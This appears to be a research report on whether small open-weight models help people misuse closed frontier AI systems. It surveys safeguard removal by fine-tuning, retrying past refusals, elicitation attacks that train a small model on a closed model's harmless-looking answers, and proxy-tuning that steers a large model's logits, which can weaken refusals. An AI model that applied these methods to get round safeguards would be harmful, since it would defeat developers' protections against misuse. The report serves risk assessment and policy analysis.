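# Do small open-weight models help people misuse closed frontier AI systems?

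## Open weights, closed services and what each lets a user do

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers the developer sets by training the model on large amounts of text. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). A closed frontier system is one of the most capable closed models together with the safeguards around it.

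A person with a small open-weight model can also use a closed frontier system, and the small model might help them get past the stronger system's safeguards or copy some of its abilities. Researchers call the resulting increase in what a person can achieve "uplift". Developers often release small open-weight models on the reasoning that a weak model can do little harm, but that reasoning considers only the small model used alone. How much uplift is possible depends heavily on what a user can see and change in each kind of model.

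### From text to probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word "jumps", for example, might split into "jump" and "s", as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains in an introduction that assumes a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

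$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $e$ is about 2.718, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1.

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example. The text so far is "The dog chased", and the only tokens in the vocabulary are "cat", "ball" and "car", with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 66%, 24% and 10%. The program then samples, meaning it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

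Users can often adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, which divides every logit before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "cat" rises to about 86%, and at a temperature of 2 it falls to about 50%. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a model's answers more predictable.

Under softmax, adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by about 2.7, so someone steering a model from outside can change which word appears with a modest change in scores. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Some services return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the final probabilities, instead of logits. In the toy case these are about −0.42, −1.42 and −2.32, and the differences between them are exactly the same as between the original logits. Log-probabilities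 for the whole vocabulary therefore give a user everything in the logits that affects the model's choice, while log-probabilities for only the top few tokens give a small part of it.

### Training, gradients and fine-tuning

During training, a program runs the model on existing text and checks how much probability the model gave to each token that came next. The lower that probability, the larger the error. The program then computes the gradient, a list of numbers, one per parameter, each showing how the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. It shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens. Computing a gradient requires the parameters, so only someone who holds the weights can do it.

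Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* states that supervised fine-tuning "is no different from pre-training" in its mechanics. In both cases the model learns to predict the next token, and only the data differ. A company might fine-tune a model on medical notes or legal contracts. Developers use similar further training to make a model polite, helpful and unwilling to assist with crimes, and fine-tuning can also undo that training.

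### How developers protect closed systems

Refusal training is the safeguard inside the model. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it is likely to refuse such requests. This does not reliably erase what the model has learned, and users sometimes find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a harmful answer anyway.

Developers of closed systems therefore add layers outside the model. Input classifiers are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check a request before the main model answers it. Output classifiers check the answer before the user receives it. The developer also controls the accounts and can cut off a user whose requests look dangerous. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists "know your customer" identity checks, monitoring for misuse and the enforcement of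 usage policies among the measures that a central service makes possible.

Finally, the developer of a closed service can undo an update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that the company could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model of about 120 billion parameters that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can stop distributing an open-weight model, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

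### What happens to the safeguards when the weights are public

Releasing the weights removes most of these layers. A developer can publish a classifier alongside its model, but a user who runs the model privately can leave the classifier out. The developer also has no accounts to suspend and no traffic to monitor. Refusal training stays in the downloaded weights, but a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, calls such techniques "often easily reversible with access to the weights".

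In practice, people do get around the safeguards on open-weight models. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them. Sometimes users don't need to modify the model at all. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, it occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got around the refusals by trying again a few times. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but added that users who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however robust they are.

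A more durable approach is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Results so far are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, and another study in which one form of filtering did not work on gpt-oss. They expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so protection against tampering can at best make this burdensome.

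The same freedom gives open weights their benefits. Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to an unusual task and rely on a version that no company can alter or withdraw. Some safety research, including some at AISI, also requires access to weights.

### Degrees of access

A user can have several levels of access between reading a model's answers and holding its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) borrows terms from software testing to distinguish black-box access, in which a user sends inputs and studies the outputs, from white-box access, in which a user can reach everything inside the model. Grey-box access covers the arrangements in between. Access to weights is "strictly stronger" than access to log-probabilities, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), because anyone with the weights can compute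 the log-probabilities. Log-probabilities in turn reveal more than text does.

| What the user can reach | Open-weight model | Closed service | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes; the user can copy and change them | No | Private use, unrestricted fine-tuning, removal of refusals |
| Gradients | Yes; the user computes them from the weights | No | Fine-tuning, and a systematic search for inputs that produce a chosen output |
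| Full probabilities (a score for every token) | Yes; the user can also alter them before sampling | Not normally | Combining the model's scores with those of another model at each step |
| Partial probabilities (the top few tokens) | Yes | On some services | Comparing the model's likeliest next tokens |
| Text only | Yes | Yes, subject to the service's safeguards | Asking questions, and saving the answers for later use |

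Papers differ on where grey-box access ends. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on a user's own data as grey-box access, while *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* classes it as white-box access. The difference matters in practice because some companies have let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API. The customer supplies the examples and the company runs the training on its own servers, so the customer can change the model without getting access to its weights.

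Companies also have commercial reasons to limit what their services return. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. Companies decide which log-probabilities each service offers, and this determines which methods are available to anyone who wants to use a small model against it. A method that adjusts the closed model's scores needs at least some probabilities, while one that learns from its answers needs only text.

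### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The loss of safeguards matters more as open-weight models approach the abilities of closed ones. AISI has tracked the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023, and in July 2026 it published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

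The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks that test skills such as finding software flaws or breaking encryption. On these, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February 2026. The higher figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack on its own. One range has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got as far on this range as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released a little under seven months earlier.

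AISI treats the ranges as the weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and they contain no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the real lag may be slightly shorter. The open-weight models are also cheaper to run. A long run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

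AISI's December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), concludes that the gap "has broadly held" while open-weight models have become more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November, performed about as well on three new ranges as a closed model from June. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reaches a similar result using a separate index, comparing its top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores behind this comparison come from only a few tests.

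The lag looks shorter on general ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put it at an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, while Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Such figures grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out. The figures also cover only publicly available closed models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

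### What "small" means

The open-weight models nearest the frontier are very large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) infers that its successor, K3.1 Pro, has the same base. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill about 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any home computer has. A lag of four to seven months therefore describes models that few individuals could run on their own equipment, and it can't be assumed to hold for small models.

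Researchers define "small" differently. *Less Is More* (2026), which concerns models that run on phones, sets the limit at about 3 billion parameters, although one of its examples has 3.8 billion. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) includes models of 1 to 12 billion, and occasionally about 20 billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers quickly enough to be practical for one person. As of 2025, that included most models below 10 billion parameters. Here, "small model" means an open-weight model of up to about 10 billion parameters.

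Ordinary users can run models of this size. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) estimates that the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, take up about 16 gigabytes in a common 16-bit format and 8 gigabytes in an 8-bit one. Running the model takes some additional memory, and fine-tuning it takes more, but a good laptop or a gaming graphics card can run the 8-bit version.

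Small open-weight models are convenient but less capable than large cloud models. *Less Is More* describes an attempt to have small models write short hints for a word game on a phone. The models sometimes stopped mid-answer, returned data in the wrong format, or used the right format but got the content wrong. Even on this simple task, they were significantly less reliable than someone used to large cloud models would expect.

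## What uplift means and the argument that small models are low risk

Judging whether small open-weight models are low risk requires measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do.

### Uplift as a difference

In its simplest form, uplift is the difference between two success rates:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success without it})$$

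Both rates must come from similar people doing the same task with the same limits on time and money. The second rate is the baseline. If 30 out of 100 people complete a task with a model and 12 out of 100 complete it without one, the uplift is 18 percentage points. The difference can also be negative. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a trial in which an AI system gave volunteers false details about the equipment, which caused substantial confusion.

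In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) measured uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They asked people with little scientific training to write attack plans. One group had a model from the start, a second had only ordinary internet search, and a third planned with internet search on the first day and revised with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some model-assisted plans earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks. Expert-level output is therefore weak evidence of uplift unless it is compared with what people produce without the model.

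Organisations also use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, while AISI uses the term for help with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for changes in performance from one model version to the next, without human participants. In this report, it always refers to what a person can achieve.

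### One example, four baselines

Suppose a developer has just released a small model, and researchers test groups of similar people on the same harmful task. The groups differ only in the tools they have. People with both the new model and a closed frontier system succeed 30% of the time (an invented figure), and also giving them older open-weight models does not raise that rate.

| Baseline | Success rate at baseline | Uplift from moving to 30% | What the uplift measures |
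|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | 25 points | The effect of both models together |
| The new small model alone | 10% | 20 points | What the closed system adds for someone who has the small model |
| The closed system alone | 12% | 18 points | What a small open-weight model adds for someone who has the closed system |
| Everything already public, including the closed system and older open-weight models | 27% | 3 points | What this release adds |

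The last row gives the marginal uplift, which is the uplift one new release adds beyond everything already public. A critic of the release could quote 25 points and its developer could quote 3, and both figures would be correctly calculated.

In the example, the small model by itself raises success from 5% to 10%, a gain of 5 points, and the closed system by itself adds 7. People with both models gain 25 points, which is 13 more than the two separate gains combined. Those 13 points come from using the models together, so neither developer would find them by testing its own model alone.

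Real studies have trouble with all of these baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, notes that search engines now include AI, so a control group with internet access may get AI help anyway. Participants may also use commercial chatbots after hours. For comparisons between models, the abstract of *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the already available models that enable the most risk. It reports that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they refer to.

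### Compliance, usefulness and extraction

Studies of attacks on closed systems often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader counts as successful. The grader may check only whether the closed model complied, so a wrong answer can count as a success.

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) studied chemistry tasks in which one wrong detail can spoil a whole procedure. To test their graders, they had a model plant realistic mistakes in good answers. A grader that counted expected technical terms caught 10.5% of the mistakes, and one that compared each part of an answer with reference answers caught 50.9%. Even the better grader missed about half, so a high attack success rate is good evidence that a safeguard failed but much weaker evidence that the user gained anything.

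Uplift against a closed system also differs from uplift taken out of it. In the first case, the small model helps a user get an answer that the system's safeguards should have blocked. The developer may be able to respond by improving a classifier or suspending the account.

A user can transfer ability from a closed model to an open-weight model by asking the closed model only questions that look harmless, then training the open-weight model on the answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues call this an elicitation attack. The closed model never complies with a harmful request, but the user ends up with a more capable model on their own equipment. Suspending the account stops the user from collecting more answers, but they keep the model they have already trained.

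An attack success rate for the closed system can't capture this kind of gain, because every answer the system gave was one it was meant to give. Kaunismaa and colleagues instead report the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{fine-tuned} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong} - \text{weak}}$$

"Weak" is the open-weight model's score before fine-tuning, "fine-tuned" is its score afterwards, and "strong" is the more capable model's score on the same test. If the scores are 3, 4 and 6, the PGR is (4 − 3) / (6 − 3), or about 33%, which means fine-tuning has closed a third of the gap between the weak and strong models.

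*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the measure to Burns and colleagues (2023), who used it for the opposite arrangement. They trained a strong model on a weak model's labels and measured how close it came to the score it would reach with correct labels.

PGR depends on the scoring scale and the choice of strong model, so a PGR of 33% doesn't mean that a user succeeds a third of the time. If the strong model had scored 9 instead of 6, the same fine-tuned model would have recovered only 17% of the gap. If answers that score 6 don't work in practice, even a PGR of 100% would bring no practical uplift. The formula also uses only one weak model as its baseline, so it leaves out what the user could have done with other public models.

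### The low-risk argument

The argument that small models are low risk starts from the claim that serious harm takes more ability than a small model has. The models with enough ability are closed, and their developers train them to refuse harmful requests. Someone planning harm can therefore get poor help from a small model that complies with harmful requests, or capable help from a closed system, but only with harmless ones. On this view, releasing another small model adds little risk.

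In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) say existing release practice follows this logic, but they argue against it. They write that the strategy in principle produces only safe releases, because only frontier models can carry out complex malicious tasks, and those models refuse them.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint publication of Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They recommend lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation, for releases well below the frontier. In their view, a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious. It says that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models that are "not capable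 enough to be dangerous", but that this depends on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

The argument that small models are low risk is weakest for harms that require little expertise. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) uses past cases to estimate the computing power needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns, assuming models below 30 billion parameters. Ten graphics chips that a buyer could find on eBay for thousands of dollars would exceed the highest estimate for any of the campaigns. Puri also cites an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. Puri concedes that it is not fully proven that models of this size could carry out the campaigns successfully, and estimates of computing power can't show whether they could. The low-risk argument is stronger for tasks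 such as a complex cyberattack, where ability is the main obstacle.

Even there, the argument tacitly assumes that people use models one at a time. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines the same assumption in a related debate. Several AI companies have said they may weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues list conditions under which this would leave the total risk of misuse unchanged. One is "no complementarities", meaning that two risky models together give a bad actor nothing extra. They consider this unlikely to hold, because different models may have different strengths.

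Jones and colleagues build a threat model without that premise. Their adversary has a set of models and, at each turn, looks at everything produced so far, chooses a model and sends it a prompt. The adversary wins by obtaining an output with the harmful property it wants, and fails if it hasn't done so within a fixed number of rounds. If the set contains only one model, this is an ordinary test of that model. A second model helps most when it has what the first one lacks, for example when one is more capable and the other is more likely to comply with harmful requests.

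The threat model also assumes that the adversary can't produce the harmful output unaided. Otherwise the adversary could get any model to copy out a finished answer, and the test would count that as misuse. Jones and colleagues tested each model alone to isolate the effect of combining models, first with a single prompt and then with the task broken into steps. Without the stepwise test, a gain from breaking up the task might look like a gain from having a second model. In their main coding test, most combinations succeeded more often than either model alone.

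### The counter-argument in four premises

The counter-argument is that a small model can add to risk through what it lets someone do with a stronger one. To apply this to a particular method and a particular release, a critic has to defend four premises:

1. Open weights give a user something the closed service withholds.
2. What the user gains carries over to the stronger model.
3. The closed service exposes what the method needs.
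4. The result exceeds what was possible without this release.

Premise 1 is usually the easiest to defend, because normally only open weights let a user compute gradients or remove refusals. But the method must depend on such a freedom. If a person could do the same thing by typing into the closed system's chat window, the small model contributes nothing.

Premise 2 can fail because models differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in "similar closed models", but a small open-weight model may not be similar enough to a closed frontier one. When the user trains a small model on a closed system's answers, the premise instead requires the closed system's ability to carry over to the small model.

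Premise 3 depends on which outputs the closed service returns. Even when text is enough, the user has to get past input and output classifiers and avoid suspension.

Premise 4 concerns marginal uplift, so it is true only if the new release improves on everything the user already has. That may include an older small model, a larger open-weight model or a jailbreak that works without a second model. Even if the first three premises are true of small models in general, the fourth could be false of almost every individual release.

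All four premises must hold for the same method. If premise 2 holds in an experiment on one pair of models, and a separate study shows that a closed service returns log-probabilities, these results don't show that the method works on that service.

### What the marginal-risk framework asks

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) contains the best-known framework for assessing claims like premise 4. It defines marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, compared with closed models or earlier technologies such as web search. Risk depends not only on uplift but also on who would attempt the harm and how well society could stop them.

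The framework has six steps. The right-hand column below applies each one to the claim that a small model helps people misuse a closed system.

| Step | What the claimant must provide | For a small model used with a closed system |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | The kind of misuse, how it would happen, who would do it and with what resources | The task, the method, and the user's skills, equipment and access to the closed system |
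| Existing risk | The level of misuse without open models | What people achieve with the closed system and other existing tools |
| Existing defences | The technical and legal protections already in place | Refusal training, classifiers and account checks, and protections outside the service |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add to the existing risk, given those defences | A comparison of success with and without the small model |
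| Ease of defence | How defenders could respond to the new risk | Whether the closed service could block the method, and at what cost to ordinary users |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on, including expected changes in technology | Whether the result would survive a change of model, price or safeguard |

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They say the studies alone were insufficient evidence of an increase in risk, but stress that the studies were not necessarily flawed.

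The framework doesn't always support releasing a model. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for sexualised images of real people made without their consent. Open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce, users could easily get around the safeguards, and there were documented victims. The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024, long before open-weight models reached the hacking abilities that AISI measured in 2026, so an evaluator would have to repeat that analysis today.

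Evaluators can also compare an open release with a hypothetical closed release of the same model. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed version would be safe, because safeguards on closed services fail too. Their framework doesn't settle whether to release a model, because it has no method for weighing benefits against risks and doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

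The framework does not require evaluators to consider models one at a time. The status quo already includes closed frontier systems, so a full analysis would count what a new model adds for people who use them. In practice, assessments often compare models with one another instead. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss models, examined how their capabilities compared with those of existing open-weight and closed models, and whether they advanced the frontier in biology and hacking. A small model would do badly on such a comparison but could still be useful in combination with a closed frontier system. Casper and colleagues list how much risk open-weight models add, compared with closed ones, among the field's unresolved questions.

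### Two hard cases

Suppose a developer releases a small model that closely resembles 99 earlier ones. In the invented example, if the new model is an exact duplicate, people still succeed 27% of the time, so its marginal uplift is zero. Withdrawing any one of the hundred models would also change nothing, but withdrawing all of them would leave people with only the closed system, and success would fall to 12%. Marginal uplift measures the effect of one decision, so it can't be used to divide responsibility for the 15-point difference among a hundred developers.

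Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker falls ill after working at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each company can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at its mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold them all liable.

The outcome changes if each release is slightly better than the last. If every new model adds 0.2 points, 99 of them add almost 20 points, although no developer sees a marginal uplift above 0.2. Tse and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both warn about this accumulation. Evaluators can easily miss it with a post-AI baseline, because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next. They would see the total rise if they also compared every release with a baseline fixed at an earlier date.

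Two models with the same test scores may also differ in how much they help bad actors. Williams and colleagues note that bad actors may not know which available model would help them most, or may have trouble switching to it. A new model that is better known or easier to run could therefore provide some marginal uplift even if it is no more capable than existing ones.

In the second case, researchers use a 7-billion-parameter model to steer an open-weight model of 70 billion parameters, and the larger model then answers requests it used to refuse. This supports premise 2, since the small model has changed the behaviour of a stronger one. It gives little support to the other premises, because the user holds the weights of both models. No closed service restricts access, and the user can read and alter every score the larger model produces. Anyone with enough computing power could also remove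 the larger model's refusals by fine-tuning it directly.

Steering might still save money, since fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it. Someone who can afford to run the larger model but not to fine-tune it would gain from the small one, and that gain would count as uplift in a test with a fixed budget. But the baseline would be an open-weight model with no outside safeguards. To get evidence about closed frontier systems, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment through a closed service's interface, with the service's safeguards running.

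## Proxy-tuning: shifting a large model's word choices with small models

Proxy-tuning steers a large model with two small ones. It leaves the large model's weights unchanged and adjusts its logits at each step, before softmax turns them into probabilities. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) presented it as a lightweight substitute for fine-tuning, for ordinary purposes such as getting a model to follow instructions or write code. The same method can also weaken a model's refusals.

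### How the method works

The method needs a large model, a small model and a tuned version of that small model. The user can tune the small model or download a version that someone else has tuned. To produce each token, a program takes four steps:

1. It runs all three models on the same text and collects a logit from each for every token in the vocabulary.
2. For each token, it subtracts the untuned small model's logit from the tuned small model's logit. The result is how much tuning raised or lowered the small model's score for that token.
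3. It adds this difference to the large model's logit for the same token.
4. It applies softmax, samples a token and adds it to the text for all three models.

In symbols, with $z$ for the logits of each model:

$$p = \text{softmax}(z_{\text{large}} + z_{\text{tuned small}} - z_{\text{untuned small}})$$

Suppose the text so far is "Heat the", the vocabulary has only three tokens, and someone has tuned the small model on recipes.

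| Next token | Large | Tuned small | Untuned small | Difference | New logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| room | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 1 | 67% | 17% |
| oven | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 | 2.5 | 24% | 77% |
| car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9% | 6% |

The large model has never trained on the recipes, but "oven" is now its most likely next word. Its original logits still affect the result. If its logit for "room" had been 4 instead of 2, the new logits would have been 3, 2.5 and 0, and "room" would have remained the most likely word, with a probability of about 60%. A user can strengthen or weaken the steering by multiplying the difference by a chosen number before adding it. When Liu and colleagues did this on a set of misleading questions, stronger steering made the answers steadily more truthful, but above a fairly low multiplier they also became less informative,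 perhaps because the model declined to answer more often.

The method assumes that tuning would change the large model's word choices in roughly the way it changed the small model's. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) had presented essentially the same formula a few months earlier in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, and called it emulated fine-tuning. Their version uses log-probabilities instead of logits, which gives the same result.

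Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model identifies that the answer should be a place, but not which place. The large untuned model gives the right city a higher probability than the wrong one, but also gives a high probability to his year of birth. Adding the difference between the small models' predictions makes the year less likely, and the right city then ranks first because the large model already rated it above the wrong one.

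They also used the formula to study what each stage of training contributes. Combining a large untuned model with the effect of small-scale tuning mostly improved factual accuracy, while combining a small untuned model with the effect of large-scale tuning mostly improved helpfulness. The first combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between a small tuned model and a large tuned one. GPT-4 graded the answers. It agreed with human fact-checkers on only 61% of a sample of 100 answers, although the researchers sided with GPT-4 in most of the disagreements they examined. The results suggest that a small model can supply a way of behaving while a large one supplies the knowledge, which would suit someone who has a compliant small model and wants better answers than it can give.

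### Results on Llama 2

Liu and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on Llama 2, an open-weight family that Meta released in 2023 with untuned and chat versions at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used the two 7-billion-parameter models to steer the larger untuned models, then compared the results with Meta's chat models. Across five measures, proxy-tuning closed an average of 91.1% of the gap between the untuned and chat models at 13 billion parameters, and 88.1% at 70 billion. The calculation is similar to performance gap recovered, but its baseline is the untuned large model's score instead of a weak model's score.

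The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter model. The two coding tests come from a separate experiment that used a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in programming for steering.

| Test | Tuned 7B alone | Untuned 70B | Proxy-tuned 70B | Directly tuned 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate, %) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems (% correct) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
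| Toxic continuations (%, lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice (% correct) | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, free answers (% true and informative) | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| Writing Python functions (% solved within 10 tries) | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| Data-science coding problems (% solved within 10 tries) | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

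The 88.1% average combines very different results. Proxy-tuning closed only about half of the gap on arithmetic, but it did better than direct tuning on free answers to misleading questions. The untuned model is also an easy baseline to beat because it barely responds to instructions. The tuned 7-billion-parameter model is a more useful comparison, because anyone who can proxy-tune already has it. Adding the 70-billion-parameter model raised that model's scores by 5.5 points on instructions and 9 on arithmetic.

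On coding, steering the larger model with a small coding model did worse than using the small model alone in three of the four tests across the two model sizes, and led by less than two points in the fourth. Liu and colleagues suggest that general training at a larger scale doesn't help once a small model has specialised in a field. If so, a user whose small model is already tuned for a specialised task may gain little from steering a larger general one.

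The experiments also showed that two small models can strongly override a large one. In another test, the small model had learned to put the final answer to each maths problem after an unusual marker. The large models had not been tuned to use this format, but after proxy-tuning they used it in more than 99.7% of their answers. Proxy-tuning can therefore turn a token that a model would almost never choose into its most likely choice.

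### Results on newer models

Llama 2 is now more than three years old, and its untuned versions left a lot of room for improvement. Results from later experiments are less uniform. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested plain proxy-tuning on four pairs of models in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, and averaged their accuracy over 11 tests of classification, question answering and simple inference.

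| Large model | Model used to steer it | Untuned large | Proxy-tuned large | Directly tuned large | Tuned steering model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | 55.9% | 84.9% | 88.6% | 85.3% |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 77.2% | 81.9% | 90.4% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 84.0% | 92.6% | 90.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 79.3% | 87.5% | 94.1% | 90.8% |

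Qwen3 14B did slightly worse with proxy-tuning than without it. In all four cases, fully fine-tuning the steering model and using it alone would have worked better. Xie and colleagues were comparing proxy-tuning with their own method, which takes the large model's predictions into account while training the small one. Their method raised Qwen3 14B to 92.1%, so the poor result reflects the simple version of the technique, not a limit on steering itself. However, their method needs some access to the large model's scores both during and after training.

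Steering helped more when the large model had knowledge that the small one lacked. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) used a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length and to check and correct itself. They applied the difference between this model and its original version to Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model without such training. On six tests of mathematics, science and coding, the small model averaged about 33% alone, the large one 35%, and the combination 42.5%, a 21.5% relative gain over the large model alone.

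The combination still fell well short of direct training. It closed 45% of the gap to a version of the large model that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples of long reasoning, and 30% of the gap to one fine-tuned on 800,000. Both versions are public, so in this case a user could have downloaded a better reasoner than proxy-tuning produced.

Differences between these experiments probably explain their results. The tests Xie and colleagues used mostly call for short answers, and a fully tuned 8-billion-parameter model gets about nine in ten of them right. The reasoning tests are much harder for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Jones and colleagues' threat model suggests a similar pattern, since a second model helps most when it has something the first one lacks.

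### Models with different vocabularies

Proxy-tuning adds and subtracts the models' scores for each token, so all three models need the same list of tokens. If one model has "jumps" as a single token and another splits it into "jump" and "s", the second model has no score for "jumps". Models from the same family usually share a token list, so most experiments use a large and a small model from one developer. For a long time this requirement also limited the risk, because a small model could steer only large models that split text the same way.

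Zhang and colleagues worked around the problem by matching each token in one vocabulary to the most similarly spelled token in the other, which they had to do only once for each pair of models. The matching is approximate, since similarly spelled tokens don't always play the same role. The team's 1.5-billion-parameter model still improved the mathematics scores of three large models from other families, by as much as 25.9 percentage points.

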